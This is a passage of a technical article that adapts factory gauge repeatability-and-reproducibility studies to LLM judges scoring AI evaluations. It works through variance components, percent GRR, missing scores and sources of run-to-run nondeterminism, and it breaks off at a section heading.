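# Gauge repeatability and reproducibility studies for nondeterministic LLM graders

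## What a gauge study measures and how it maps onto an LLM grader

A gauge repeatability and reproducibility study (gauge study for short) is a manufacturing experiment in which inspectors measure the same parts several times to find out how much of the variation in the readings comes from the measuring and how much from the parts. The same question arises when a language model scores an AI evaluation. Suppose a developer will release an AI system only if the transcript of a safety test scores at least 7 out of 10. Three runs of the grader, on the same transcript with the same instructions, give scores of 7, 8 and 6. The first two scores would allow the release and the third would block it, though the system has not changed. These numbers are invented, but the behaviour is common enough that *Rating Roulette* (2025) is entirely about it.

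A *grader* is a language model, called the *judge model*, with scoring instructions for turning a piece of AI output into a score or verdict. The fixed transcript or response it grades is a *case*. Many papers call the whole arrangement an autograder or "LLM-as-a-judge". Evaluators use graders because people are slow and expensive. *LLM judges on trial*, a post from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), gives this reason and mentions evaluations such as tests of whether a model could help with cyberattacks or copy itself beyond human control. The output can be a pass or fail, a rating on a scale, or a count of mistakes. On the AILuminate safety benchmark, the grader judges whether a response violates the standard in any of 12 hazard categories. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (Messing, 2026) shows how much that verdict depends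 on the judge model.

*Making Sense of Gage R&R Analysis* (Harkins, 2025) starts with an equation that applies to any of these scores: Y = T + e. Y is the reading, T is the true value, which is usually unknown, and e is the measurement error.

That error has a random part and a systematic part, and a gauge study measures only the random part. The international vocabulary of metrology, JCGM (2012), defines *random error* as the part that varies unpredictably when someone repeats the measurement. Systematic error stays constant or varies predictably, and *bias* is an estimate of it. Stanford AIMS Lab's textbook chapter *Reliability* gives the example of a thermometer that always reads two degrees too high, which is consistent but wrong. The scores for the transcript above can have both kinds of error. If a panel of experts agrees that it deserves a 5, then the three scores average 7, the estimated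 bias is +2, and the random errors are 0, +1 and −1. A thousand more runs would give a more precise average but wouldn't remove the bias. A grader that scored the transcript 7, 7 and 7 would have the same bias and still look flawless in a gauge study. Graders do seem to have biases of this kind. AISI lists preferences for longer outputs and for outputs from the judge model's own family.

### Three inspectors and ten parts

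In a common factory design, three inspectors each measure ten parts three times, for a total of 90 readings. Harkins describes the kind of tool that needs such a study, a telescoping gauge for deep holes such as engine cylinders. The inspector lowers it into the hole, lets two spring-loaded rods push out against the wall, locks them, lifts the gauge out and measures across the rods with a micrometer, and each step can change the reading.

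*Repeatability* is the variation between readings when the same inspector measures the same part with the same gauge under the same conditions. Friction, dust and wear contribute to it. *Reproducibility* is the variation that appears when different inspectors measure the same part. For example, one inspector may seat the gauge deeper than the others or lock the rods more firmly.

Sources define reproducibility differently. SAS's *Terminology*, a glossary for statistical software, limits it to differences between the inspectors' averages. JMP's *About the Gauge R&R Method* (2026) also includes the interaction, which is variation specific to a particular pairing of inspector and part. For example, one inspector might read one awkward part high but agree with everyone else about the other nine. The wider definition is better for LLM graders because two judge models can have identical averages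 and still disagree about which transcripts are dangerous, which is the main concern in a safety evaluation.

An inspector who always reads 0.02 mm high has a bias that repeating that inspector's measurements will never reveal. If the study includes three inspectors, the differences between their biases show up as reproducibility variation, and only the bias that all three share stays hidden.

SAS recommends choosing parts that represent the whole operating range of the process, because the study compares the measurement error with the spread among the parts. If the parts were ten nearly identical cylinders, that spread would be so small that even a good gauge's error would look large.

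### Parts become cases, inspectors become configurations

In AI evaluation, the part becomes a case, and the trial becomes a repeated call to the grader with identical text. The inspector becomes a *grader configuration*, which is one judge model with one prompt wording and one set of sampling settings, such as temperature, which controls how random the model's word choices are. A grader's repeatability is the variation between repeated scores of the same case by the same configuration. Its reproducibility is the variation between different configurations' scores of the same case. Ten transcripts, each scored three times by each of three configurations, again give 90 scores, and the 7, 8 and 6 would fill one of the thirty cells.

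Factory practice already allows a broad definition of "operator". SAS notes that it can be any condition that affects the measurements, such as a set-up procedure on an automated line. NIST's *Gauge R & R studies*, an outline in the US standards agency's statistics handbook, lists configurations alongside operators and gauges as things to plan for.

The mapping is still inexact in several ways. Three inspectors share one gauge and one written procedure, so any differences between their readings come from the people. Grader configurations can differ in several settings at once. If one pairs a large judge model with a long prompt at temperature 0, and another pairs a small model with a short prompt at temperature 1, a gap between their scores could come from any of the three differences. To separate these effects, a study can cross the factors, running every judge model with every wording.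 Kishore (2026), in *How many prompts, models, and runs?*, works through such a design on simulated data: 120 written responses, four wordings, three models and five runs, for 7,200 scores. Messing applied a crossed design to AILuminate and found that the choice of judge mattered far more than the main effect of the wording. A study that always changed both together could not have shown this.

Temperature fits the inspector's role worst because it changes the size of the repeatability error itself. Kishore points out that a low temperature makes repeated runs agree better but does not reduce differences between prompts or between models.

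A reworded prompt counts as another inspector only if it measures the same thing. For Kishore, a paraphrase that adds a criterion is a different instrument. Listing the score descriptions in reverse order keeps the judgement the same, but also deducting points for a preachy tone changes it. The rule is harder to apply than it looks, because Kishore lets the requested output format vary between wordings, while Messing requires the answer format to stay fixed, along with the rubric, the inserted content, the reasoning level and the scoring mode. Variation "between prompts" can therefore mean somewhat different things in two careful studies.

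A deeper difference is that a cylinder has a true diameter T whether or not anybody measures it, while a rubric score for "how harmful is this reply" may have no true value beyond what experts agree on. Metrology has a milder form of this problem. JCGM acknowledges that the definition of a quantity is never complete, so a set of true values may fit it. It also recognises *conventional* values, which people assign by agreement for a purpose, such as 9.80665 metres per second squared for the standard acceleration of free fall. An expert panel's score for a transcript works in much the same way. It gives the evaluator something to estimate bias against, though another panel might have settled on another number.

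Repeatability and reproducibility can still be estimated without T, because both compare readings only with other readings. The remaining variance, which belongs to the cases, is harder to interpret. In a factory it reflects real differences in diameter, but with graders it reflects whatever the configurations jointly respond to, which could include length or style. In *Can We Trust This Evaluation?*, Ba, Mancenido and Pan (2026) model judge panels and estimate a quantity for each item that represents the panel's consensus, without claiming that the consensus is correct.

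Unlike millimetres, rubric points may not be evenly spaced. According to the Stanford chapter, the gap between "poor" and "fair" need not equal the gap between "good" and "excellent", but the usual variance calculations treat every step as the same size. The chapter describes this simplification as usually defensible with five or more roughly evenly spaced categories.

LLM graders are easier to study than human inspectors in one respect. An inspector may remember the last reading and drift towards it, whereas separate calls to a judge model share no conversation, so each reading is automatically made without knowledge of the others.

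### Why the transcripts must be frozen

All of this assumes that the case stays the same between trials. AI systems are as variable as graders, so an evaluator who reruns the whole pipeline gets a new answer as well as a new score each time.

Suppose that a system's answers to one prompt differ in quality with a standard deviation of 1.5 points, and that the grader's repeated scores for any single answer have a standard deviation of 0.8. If the evaluator generates a new answer for each score and the two sources of variation are independent, their variances add to 2.25 + 0.64 = 2.89, which is a standard deviation of 1.7. An evaluator who records all of this variation as poor repeatability reports more than twice the grader's true standard deviation. A factory inspector would make the same mistake by measuring a new part for every reading and attributing all the variation to the gauge.

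The Stanford chapter opens with an example of this problem. A colleague reruns an evaluation of ten language models, and the top two swap places. The prompt template, the random seed and the set of annotators have all changed slightly, and nobody could tell from the rankings alone which change caused the swap.

Freezing the outputs means generating them once, saving them with everything else the grader sees (such as tool call results), and sending identical text on every trial. Messing's safety analysis does this by treating each prompt-response pair as one item and keeping the tested system's own variation in a separate layer. Zhu and Zhang (2026), in *Clean Engineering, Unstable Measurement*, also checked a cryptographic hash of every request against a plan they had fixed in advance, so differences between repeated readings could not come from the input.

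The system's own variability still matters for a release decision, because a model that refuses a dangerous request nine times out of ten is riskier than one that always refuses. An evaluator can study this variability by saving several answers to the same prompt and entering each as a separate case, so that it counts as part-to-part variation.

A frozen set also has to cover the range of transcripts that the grader will score in use. Messing reports that 94% of AILuminate verdicts were "safe" and that the variance was concentrated in the few borderline cases, where judges disagreed about whether a refusal was adequate. A gauge study that used only plainly harmless transcripts would miss those borderline cases.

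### The same experiment under another name

Most researchers who separate the sources of grader variation use *generalizability theory* and never mention gauges. The method comes from educational testing, where different teachers can give the same essay different marks. It splits the single error term of classical test theory, the e in Y = T + e, into parts with separate causes. This made it a natural choice once language models began to mark essays. *Exploring LLM Autoscoring Reliability in Large-Scale Writing Assessments Using Generalizability Theory* (2025) applies it to human and LLM scores on the Advanced Placement exam in Chinese.

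In generalizability theory, a *facet* is a measurement condition that could have been different, such as the prompt wording, the judge model or the run. A *G-study* estimates how much variance each facet and each interaction contributes, which is what a gauge study does. A *D-study* uses those estimates to project how reliable the scores would be if they were averaged over a planned number of wordings, models and runs. Reliability is the share of score variance that comes from real differences between the things measured. In Kishore's simulated data, four calls per response give a projected reliability of .84 when spread over four prompt wordings on one model, and .88 when spread over two wordings on each of two models. Five calls to a single configuration reach only .78.

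| Factory | LLM grader | Generalizability theory |
|---|---|---|
| Part | Case | Object of measurement |
| Inspector | Grader configuration | One combination of prompt and model |
| Trial | Repeated call | Run |
| Part-to-part variation | Differences between cases | Universe-score variance |
| Repeatability | Variation between repeated scores from one configuration | Run-to-run residual |
| Reproducibility | Variation when the configuration changes | Prompt and model components, with all their interactions |
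| Gauge study | Several configurations scoring the same frozen cases repeatedly | G-study |
| Choosing how many readings to average | Choosing how many wordings, models and calls to average | D-study |

The top row pairs the part with the case, its natural counterpart, but the object of measurement can also be the system. *Ask Which, Not How Good* (2026) uses the system because a leaderboard is meant to tell systems apart. This choice changes which variation counts as error.

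As of early December 2026, nobody appears to have published a full gauge study of an LLM grader. In such a study, several configurations would score the same cases several times, and the result would be reported as *percent GRR*, the standard deviation of the measurement error as a percentage of the standard deviation of all scores. Factories compare this figure with cut-offs of 10% and 30%. Two papers come close. In one, Ba and colleagues cite the car industry's measurement manual and adapt its scheme to panels of judge models. Their sources of variation are items, judges and deliberate perturbations, such as a swapped answer order or a stricter rubric. But their goal is a risk score for each verdict, so that people can review the doubtful ones.

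Zhu and Zhang cite the same manual and treat the judge model as an instrument that must pass inspection before anyone relies on its readings. Their judge failed because agreement was 0.78 when they replayed identical requests the next day, below the 0.99 they had required in advance. Their search found no earlier work that had measured an LLM grader's noise before setting a pass mark, as industrial inspectors do.

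Plenty of other work measures parts of what a gauge study measures. *MÖVE* (2026), a benchmark for the German public sector, has one judge model score 200 instances per task ten times each and separately examines whether different judge models agree. These amount to the two halves of a gauge study, under the names "within-judge stability" and "inter-judge agreement". *Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory* uses a different method, taken from exam design, to test, among other things, whether a judge stays consistent when its instructions change slightly. The main thing missing is the factory's way of reporting results, so anyone who wants a percent GRR for an LLM grader today has to calculate it from variance components published for another purpose.

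## The calculation, worked through on grader scores

The standard gauge study has a *crossed* design, which means every configuration scores every case the same number of times. If each configuration scored its own batch of transcripts instead, a low average could come from a harsh grader or a bad batch, and we could not tell which from the scores.

The example in this section is invented. Three grader configurations each score the same 20 frozen transcripts three times, on a scale from 1 to 10. That makes 180 scores in 60 cells, with three scores for each pair of configuration and transcript.

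### The model and its assumptions

The model treats every score as a sum of five terms:

score = overall mean + case + configuration + case-by-configuration interaction + repeat error

In symbols, Yᵢⱼₖ = μ + Cᵢ + Gⱼ + (CG)ᵢⱼ + Eᵢⱼₖ, where Yᵢⱼₖ is the kth score that configuration j gives to case i.

Suppose the overall mean is 6.0 and one transcript is 2.0 points better than average. The configuration that scores it is 0.4 points harsher than average overall, and a further 0.9 points harsher on this transcript. The random error on this call is +0.3, so the score is 6.0 + 2.0 − 0.4 − 0.9 + 0.3 = 7.0. The analyst sees only the 7. A gauge study can't split a single score into these terms, but it can estimate the variance of each term across the whole set of scores, which is called a *variance component*.

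*The VARCOMP Procedure*, the SAS manual page for a program that does this calculation, lists the assumptions: the four effects are random, independent of one another, and normally distributed with a mean of zero. Because the effects are independent, their variances add up to the total variance of the scores.

Grader scores meet these assumptions only roughly. They are whole numbers with a floor and a ceiling, so a transcript that deserves a 10 can't get an 11, and repeat scores will agree more closely at the ends of the scale than in the middle. When many scores sit at the floor or ceiling, Kishore recommends publishing the score distribution and checking the results against an ordinal mixed model, which treats scores as ranked categories without assuming they are evenly spaced.

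The model also uses a single repeat variance for all configurations. If one configuration runs at temperature 0 with a repeat variance of 0, and the other two have variances of 0.2 and 1.0, the analysis will return the average, 0.4, which matches none of them. Anyone who mixes temperatures in a gauge study should check each configuration's repeat variance before pooling the variances.

Finally, the model treats the three configurations as a random sample from a larger population of acceptable ones. Analysts don't choose judge models at random, but they need this assumption to generalise to configurations outside the study.

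### From mean squares to variance components

Analysis of variance (ANOVA) reduces the 180 scores to four *mean squares*. The case mean square is the variance of the 20 transcript averages multiplied by nine, the number of scores in each average. The configuration mean square is the variance of the three configuration averages multiplied by 60, the number of scores in each. The repeat mean square is the average variance within the 60 cells. The interaction mean square reflects how far the cell averages are from the values expected from the case and configuration averages.

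Each mean square has *degrees of freedom*, the number of independent pieces of information used to compute it. Twenty case averages give 19 degrees of freedom because their deviations from the overall mean sum to zero, so any 19 deviations determine the last one.

Every mean square except the one for repeats is a mixture of several variances. The *expected mean square*, its long-run average if someone ran the same study many times, shows what the mixture contains:

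| Source | Degrees of freedom | Mean square | Expected mean square |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cases | 19 | 30.10 | Var(repeat) + 3 Var(interaction) + 9 Var(case) |
| Configurations | 2 | 7.30 | Var(repeat) + 3 Var(interaction) + 60 Var(configuration) |
| Interaction | 38 | 1.30 | Var(repeat) + 3 Var(interaction) |
| Repeats | 120 | 0.40 | Var(repeat) |

The multipliers count how many scores share an effect. Three scores in a cell share an interaction effect, nine scores share a case and 60 share a configuration. Setting each observed mean square equal to its expected value gives four equations in four unknowns, which are easiest to solve from the bottom row up:

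- Var(repeat) = 0.40
- Var(interaction) = (1.30 − 0.40) / 3 = 0.30
- Var(configuration) = (7.30 − 1.30) / 60 = 0.10
- Var(case) = (30.10 − 1.30) / 9 = 3.20

The subtractions remove noise that comes from other sources of variation. For example, the three configuration averages have a variance of 7.30 / 60, or about 0.122. Some of this comes from interaction and repeat error, which would make the averages differ even if the configurations were equally harsh. That error contributes 1.30 / 60, or about 0.022, and subtracting it leaves 0.10.

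Repeatability is the repeat variance, 0.40. Reproducibility, in the wider definition that includes the interaction, is 0.10 + 0.30 = 0.40. They sum to a measurement error variance of 0.80, and adding the case variance of 3.20 gives a total of 4.00. Reliability is the case variance divided by the total, 3.20 / 4.00 = 0.80.

Three quarters of the reproducibility variance comes from the interaction between configuration and transcript, so the configurations' scores differ mostly on individual transcripts. Their averages typically differ from the overall mean by only a third of a point.

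The answers change if the analyst treats the three configurations as *fixed*, meaning that they are the only ones of interest. Penn State's *The Two Factor Mixed Models* applies two versions of this model to a factory study. In the "restricted" version, the analyst subtracts the repeat mean square from the case mean square instead of the interaction mean square. Here that gives a case variance of (30.10 − 0.40) / 9 = 3.30. The extra 0.10 is a third of the interaction variance, which now counts as a real difference between transcripts. The "unrestricted" version keeps the case variance at 3.20. According to Penn State, statisticians don't fully agree on when to use each version, so a published case variance is hard to interpret unless the paper states which one it used.

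### Percent GRR is a ratio of standard deviations

Percent GRR compares the standard deviation of the measurement error with the standard deviation of all scores:

percent GRR = 100 × √(0.80 / 4.00) = 100 × 0.894 / 2.000 = 44.7%

The share of variance due to measurement error is 100 × 0.80 / 4.00 = 20%. Both figures describe the same grader.

| Source | Variance | Share of variance | Standard deviation | Percent of total standard deviation |
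|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repeatability | 0.40 | 10.0% | 0.632 | 31.6% |
| Reproducibility | 0.40 | 10.0% | 0.632 | 31.6% |
| Measurement error (both) | 0.80 | 20.0% | 0.894 | 44.7% |
| Cases | 3.20 | 80.0% | 1.789 | 89.4% |
| Total | 4.00 | 100.0% | 2.000 | 100.0% |

In the last column, measurement error and cases add up to 134% because independent variances add, but standard deviations combine like the sides of a right-angled triangle. Ermer (2006), in *Improved Gage R&R Measurement Studies*, illustrates this with a triangle whose sides are 3, 4 and 5. If the error has a standard deviation of 3 and the parts have one of 4, the readings have one of 5. The error and part standard deviations are then 60% and 80% of the total, but their shares of the variance are 36% and 64%, which add up to 100%.

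Ermer regards the ratio of standard deviations as a mistake in the car industry's measurement manual because it exaggerates every source of error. In one of Ermer's examples, the manual's percentages for equipment, inspectors and parts sum to 130.62%. The objection is fair if readers treat the percentages as shares of a whole, but the ratio is a legitimate way to compare sizes. Standard deviations are also in the same units as the scores, so an error of 0.894 points can be read directly on a 10-point scale, unlike a variance of 0.80 squared points.

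Software often multiplies the standard deviations by a constant before printing them. Minitab's *All statistics and graphs for Crossed Gage R&R Study* gives a default of 6, because six standard deviations cover about 99.73% of a normal distribution. SAS's sample reports use 5.15, for 99% coverage. With a constant of 6, the scores that one transcript in the example could receive from different configurations and calls span 5.4 points, more than half the scale. The constant cancels in percent GRR because it appears in both the numerator and the denominator.

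Confusing the two percentages can change the verdict on a gauge. The manual's data, from three inspectors who measured ten parts three times each, give a measurement error of 7.76% by variance and 27.86% by standard deviation. BPI Consulting's *Three Ways to Analyze a Gage R&R Study* (2015) reports that the manual accepts this gauge because 7.76% is under the 10% cut-off. The same gauge is only marginal by standard deviation. Since 10% of the standard deviation corresponds to 1% of the variance, the two measures need different cut-offs.

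The same mistake is easy to make with LLM graders. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) repeated pointwise scoring 50 times for two judge models and attributed 44.7% of the score variance to noise within questions. The invented grader's percent GRR also happens to be 44.7%, but that figure is a ratio of standard deviations, not a share of variance. Taking the square root of the paper's variance share gives a comparable ratio of about 67%, so those judges were much noisier than the grader in the example.

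### The number of distinct categories

The number of distinct categories is a rough count of the groups into which a gauge can reliably sort the parts. The formula is 1.41 times the standard deviation of the cases, divided by that of the measurement error, rounded down:

1.41 × 1.789 / 0.894 = 2.82, which becomes 2

Minitab's *Methods and formulas for number of distinct categories* describes this statistic as the number of non-overlapping confidence intervals that would span the range of the product. With two categories, an evaluator can sort transcripts only into high and low, even though the grader scores them from 1 to 10. The minimum is 1, which means the gauge can't tell the parts apart.

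Because the count is rounded down, a small change in error variance can shift it by a whole category. If the error variance in the example fell from 0.80 to 0.70, the unrounded figure would rise from 2.82 to 3.01 and the count would rise from 2 to 3. It is better to publish the unrounded figure too.

The number of categories adds no information beyond reliability and percent GRR, because all three depend only on R, the ratio of case variance to error variance, which is 3.20 / 0.80 = 4 here. Reliability is R / (1 + R), percent GRR is 100 / √(1 + R), and the unrounded number of categories is 1.41 × √R. *A Review of Measurement System Uncertainty Handoffs Across the Manufacturing Decision Lifecycle* (Jiang and Yang, 2026) lists further versions, including two conventions for the "signal-to-noise ratio", √R and √(2R). The example gives 2.0 under the first and 2.8 under the second, so a signal-to-noise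 ratio should be reported with its formula.

### The older method uses ranges

Before computers were common, factories estimated the same quantities from ranges, which an inspector could work out by hand. SAS's *Average and Range Method* gives the steps. The analyst takes the range (highest minus lowest) in each cell, averages the ranges and multiplies by a constant (0.5908 for three repeats) to get a standard deviation. The range of the inspectors' averages gives reproducibility, after a correction for leftover repeat error, and the range of the part averages gives the part-to-part variation.

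On the manual's data, BPI Consulting finds an average range of 0.342, so the repeatability standard deviation is 0.342 × 0.5908 = 0.202. The three inspectors' averages span 0.445, which gives a reproducibility standard deviation of 0.230. Percent GRR, a ratio of standard deviations, is 26.68%, close to the 27.86% from ANOVA. BPI compares the 26.68% with ANOVA's 7.76%, but the 7.76% is a share of variance, and that difference in units accounts for nearly all of the gap. Squaring 26.68% to convert it to a share of variance gives about 7.1%.

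The two methods agree on those data because the inspectors and parts had no detectable interaction, which the range method has no term for. They differ on a set of gasket measurements supplied by SAS. The range method gives a combined repeatability and reproducibility of 0.2349, and SAS's *Variance Components Method* gives 0.3431. The estimates of repeatability and of differences between inspectors barely change, and almost all of the increase comes from an interaction of 0.2434. Measurement error rises from 25% to 33% of total variation.

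LLM graders are more like the gaskets. In the invented example, suppose the ranges gave the same standard deviations for the cells and averages as ANOVA's squares do. The range method would then give a percent GRR of 36.5% instead of 44.7%. Its figure is lower partly because it leaves out the interaction and partly because it doesn't remove measurement noise from the case averages, which Ermer also criticises. The method also doesn't work if a score is missing. Since no one has to do the arithmetic by hand any more, there is little reason to use the range method on a grader.

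### Negative variance estimates

Subtracting one mean square from another can easily give a negative variance estimate, even though a variance can't be negative. This happens when the true variance component is small and the mean square that should be larger comes out smaller by chance.

A Purdue University lecture, *Factorial Experiment with Random Effects*, has a factory example with 20 parts, three inspectors and two repeats. The interaction mean square is 0.71 and the repeat mean square is 0.99, so the estimated interaction variance is (0.71 − 0.99) / 2 = −0.14. Real grader data also produce negative variance estimates. *CyclicJudge* (2026), which splits the variance of LLM-judge scores on the MT-Bench benchmark, got them for how much a system's answers to the same question vary, and set them to zero for Gemini and Claude.

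The most common fix is to set negative estimates to zero, and *Evaluating Nonuniform Dependability Across Response Conditions* (2026), on automated essay scoring, does this. The raw estimates are right on average over many studies, so replacing only the negative ones makes the average slightly too high. SigmaZone's *Variance Components*, the documentation of a statistics package, describes the sensible practice of reporting the raw figure next to the zero.

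Another fix is to drop the interaction from the model and pool its data with the repeats. Minitab does this when the interaction isn't statistically significant at the 5% level. In the manual's data, the interaction mean square was 0.020 and the repeat mean square 0.046, and pooling gave a repeatability variance of 0.040. Pooling is risky in a small grader study, because there may be too little data for a real interaction to reach significance, and the analyst would then drop the component that matters most. In the invented example, the ratio of the two mean squares is 1.30 / 0.40 = 3.25, so the interaction would easily pass the test and stay in the model.

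An estimate of zero is also possible for the variance between the items being measured, where it is more serious. *Universal inference for variance components* (2025) analyses a study in which three operators measured ten resistors, and the estimated variance between resistors is zero. Taken at face value, this means all the variation was measurement error and percent GRR was 100%. The usual confidence intervals are unreliable when an estimate is zero, and the paper develops intervals that remain valid in that case.

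Whichever fix the analyst chooses, Jiang and Yang point out that it changes the statistical procedure and belongs in the write-up.

### Three configurations are very few

The example's four components rest on very different amounts of information. The repeat variance has 120 degrees of freedom, and under the model's assumptions its exact 95% confidence interval runs from 0.32 to 0.52. The configuration variance of 0.10 rests on three averages, with 2 degrees of freedom.

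The Purdue lecture shows how bad this can get. Its inspectors have an estimated variance of 0.015, and the 95% interval runs from 0.002 to 270,781. The lecture uses Satterthwaite's approximation, which gives a difference between two mean squares its own effective degrees of freedom. For the configurations in the grader example, the formula is

(7.30 − 1.30)² / (7.30² / 2 + 1.30² / 38) = 1.35

and the resulting interval runs from 0.02 to about 18.5. Scores between 1 and 10 can't have a variance much above 20, so the upper limit rules out almost nothing. The approximation is at its weakest with so few degrees of freedom. A simpler calculation, which treats the interaction mean square as exactly right, gives 0.01 to 4.8. Even that range includes values larger than the variance between the transcripts themselves.

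With the other components held at their estimates, the simpler interval would give a percent GRR between 43% and 80%. The 44.7% is near the bottom of that range.

The remedy for this uncertainty is more configurations. More repeats don't help at all, and more transcripts help very little. If a study with ten configurations, which would take 600 calls instead of 180, produced the same mean squares, the simpler interval for the configuration variance would shrink to 0.04 to 0.38, and percent GRR would lie between 43% and 50%. Kishore advises writing six to ten vetted paraphrases of the prompt, since wordings are easy to produce. Judge models are harder to find, and Kishore's simulated study with three of them has an interval of 0.020 to 4.136 around an estimate of 0.077. For models, Kishore suggests reporting the interval, using Bayesian methods, or treating the models as fixed and making narrower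 claims.

The number of cases also matters because it affects how precisely we can estimate the case variance, which is in the denominator of percent GRR. Minitab's *Gage R&R Study (Crossed)* reports that in simulations of the classic factory design, with ten parts, three inspectors and two repeats, the estimated standard deviation of the parts can be off by 35% to 40% at 90% confidence. Getting within 20% takes about 35 parts, and within 10% about 135. Minitab says that measuring 35 parts several times may not be feasible in many factories. For an LLM grader, 135 transcripts with three configurations and three repeats come to 1,215 calls, which most evaluation teams could afford.

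### Designs without repeats

To save money, many evaluators have each configuration score each case only once. The repeat row then disappears from the ANOVA table, because a cell with one score has no variance inside it. The interaction row's expected mean square is Var(repeat) + Var(interaction), and no other row can separate the two. *Ask Which, Not How Good* ran every judgement three times because "a single-run design cannot compute its own noise floor". *Evaluating Nonuniform Dependability Across Response Conditions* has 14,400 essay scores but only one per cell, so its highest-order interaction cannot be separated from error.

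With one score per cell, the invented grader would have, on average, a single combined figure of 0.70 instead of the full study's separate figures of 0.30 and 0.40. The total measurement error would still be 0.80, so percent GRR for a single score would still be 44.7%. Someone who wants only that percentage doesn't need repeats.

An evaluator who assumes that all of the 0.70 is repeat noise will underestimate the error that remains after averaging repeated calls. For five calls to the same configuration, the evaluator would expect an error variance of 0.10 + 0.70 / 5 = 0.24. But averaging doesn't reduce the interaction, because the configuration is equally harsh on a given transcript every time, so the actual variance is 0.10 + 0.30 + 0.40 / 5 = 0.48, twice as much. Two repeats per cell are enough to separate the interaction from repeat noise and prevent this mistake.

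### Missing scores and the mixed model

Some of the 180 calls will fail. The judge model may refuse to score a transcript, or wrap its answer in text the parser can't read. The ANOVA formulas above then no longer apply, because they require three scores per cell, nine per case and 60 per configuration.

The usual solution is a mixed model fitted by *restricted maximum likelihood* (REML), which doesn't need equal numbers. It uses the covariance between pairs of scores, which measures how much they tend to be high or low together. Two scores of the same transcript from the same configuration share the case, configuration and interaction effects, so in the example their covariance is 3.20 + 0.10 + 0.30 = 3.60. If the configurations differ, the scores share only the case effect, and the covariance is 3.20. Scores of different transcripts from the same configuration have a covariance of 0.10,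 and scores that share neither have zero covariance. A computer searches for the four variances that make the observed scores most probable under this pattern. A missing score removes some pairs from the calculation but doesn't invalidate the rest. The method is called "restricted" because it uses only differences between scores, so that having to estimate the overall mean doesn't bias the variances downwards.

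In the R package lme4, which Kishore uses, the model takes one line:

```
lmer(score ~ 1 + (1|case) + (1|config) + (1|case:config), REML = TRUE)
```

The 1 after the tilde is the overall mean, each term in brackets is a random effect, and the program adds the repeat error automatically. Kishore's formula has more terms because it includes separate effects for prompt and judge model.

When the data are balanced and none of the ANOVA estimates is negative, REML gives the same answers as the hand calculation. Kishore found that the two agreed to three decimals on simulated scores. Deleting 3% of those scores at random then changed no variance component by more than 0.001.

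REML never produces a negative variance, because its search doesn't go below zero. On the Purdue data, it estimates the interaction variance as exactly zero and the repeat variance as 0.88, compared with 0.99 from ANOVA. An analyst would also get 0.88 by dropping the interaction and pooling its sum of squares with that of the repeats, so the two fixes give the same result on balanced data like these. REML doesn't make up for having too few inspectors, and its interval for the variance between them runs from 0.001 to 3.7 trillion.

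Kishore deleted scores at random, which is the easy case. Real failures may cluster, for example when a judge model refuses to score the most harmful transcripts. The missing scores would then come mostly from one end of the scale, and REML can correct for that only to the extent that the remaining scores for those transcripts reflect it. If every configuration refuses the same transcript, that transcript drops out of the study. Kishore recommends reporting the failure rate and parsing rules with the results. Counting failures per transcript and per configuration would show whether they cluster.

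The worst option is to fill the gap with a default score. Suppose a cell should contain three 7s, but one reply fails to parse and the pipeline records it as a 1. The variance in that cell becomes 12. This one formatting error raises the repeat variance, averaged over the 60 cells, from 0.40 to about 0.60, an increase of about 50% that looks like grader noise.

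## Repeatability when the same grader sees the same case again

In published measurements, repeat noise ranges from almost none to nearly random verdicts. It depends on the judge model, the scoring criterion and, most of all, the case.

### Why identical calls give different scores

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, and the software draws one. Suppose a grader that answers with a bare score gives 7 a probability of 60%, 8 a probability of 30% and 6 a probability of 10%. Its repeated scores will have a mean of 7.2 and a standard deviation of 0.6, even if the probabilities are exactly the same on every call.

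Many graders write an explanation before the score, which adds hundreds of sampled tokens. Each token depends on the ones before it, so an early difference can grow. If one run starts by noting that the reply refused the request, and another by noting that the reply named a chemical, the two explanations may rely on different evidence and lead to different scores. By the time the model reaches the score, its explanation may have made one number almost certain. An evaluator who looks only at that number's probability could therefore miss that a fresh run might give a different score.

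The probabilities can also shift slightly between calls because computers round, and the order in which they add numbers can change the rounded result. *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of adding 0.0016, 0.0027 and 1.0 in BF16, a 16-bit number format that many language models use. Just above 1, the numbers BF16 can represent are about 0.0078 apart. If the computer adds the two small numbers first, their sum of 0.0043 is more than half that gap, so the total rounds up to 1.0078. If it adds 0.0016 to 1.0 first, the result rounds back to 1.0, and the same happens when it then adds 0.0027.

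Such differences are harmless when one token is far more probable than the rest, but they can change which token is chosen when the top two are nearly tied. In one of Yuan and colleagues' examples, a model gave "know" a probability of 49.75% and "have" 43.91%. In another run on the same question, "have" led by 46.65% to 46.64%, and the two answers diverged from there.

The order of addition depends on the server's load. Servers process many users' requests together in batches, and the software divides up its sums differently for batches of different sizes. Because the load varies, the batch size changes from one call to the next for reasons the evaluator can't see. Horace He and Thinking Machines Lab identified this as the main cause of varying answers at temperature zero in *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (September 2025). The lab argued that a typical pass through a language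 model contains no step whose result depends on which parallel processor core finishes first. Engineers had tended to blame that unpredictable finishing order, and *Notes & Learnings* (2025), a reader's summary of the article, starts from this older explanation. When the lab sent 1,000 identical requests to Qwen3-235B at temperature zero, it got 80 different outputs, according to *the hidden math bug that makes ai unpredictable*. All of them began with the same 102 tokens.

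The lab released code that keeps the order of addition the same for every batch size, though it runs more slowly. Evaluators who run an open-weight judge model on their own machines can use it, but with a hosted model the provider decides which code to run.

Long reasoning makes the problem worse. Yuan and colleagues ran four models of 7 or 8 billion parameters at temperature zero in twelve settings, combining two GPU types, two GPU counts and three batch sizes. On AIME'24, a set of 30 competition maths problems, the accuracy of a small reasoning model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 had a standard deviation of 9.15 percentage points across the settings, or nearly three problems. The length of its answers to a given problem had a standard deviation of about 9,200 tokens. For Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which doesn't reason at length, the standard deviation of accuracy was 1.71 points. Both models became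 almost perfectly stable on this test when the calculations used 32-bit numbers. The models were solving problems rather than grading, but a grader that reasons for thousands of tokens has as many opportunities to diverge.

A provider can also change the model's number format. In *Greedy Decoding Is Not Precision-Invariant*, Du and Khan (2026) switched from BF16 to another 16-bit format on the same hardware and got different text on 49% to 100% of prompts, depending on the model and benchmark. These figures overstate the effect on a grader, because different text often leads to the same verdict.

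### Temperature zero can hide a close call

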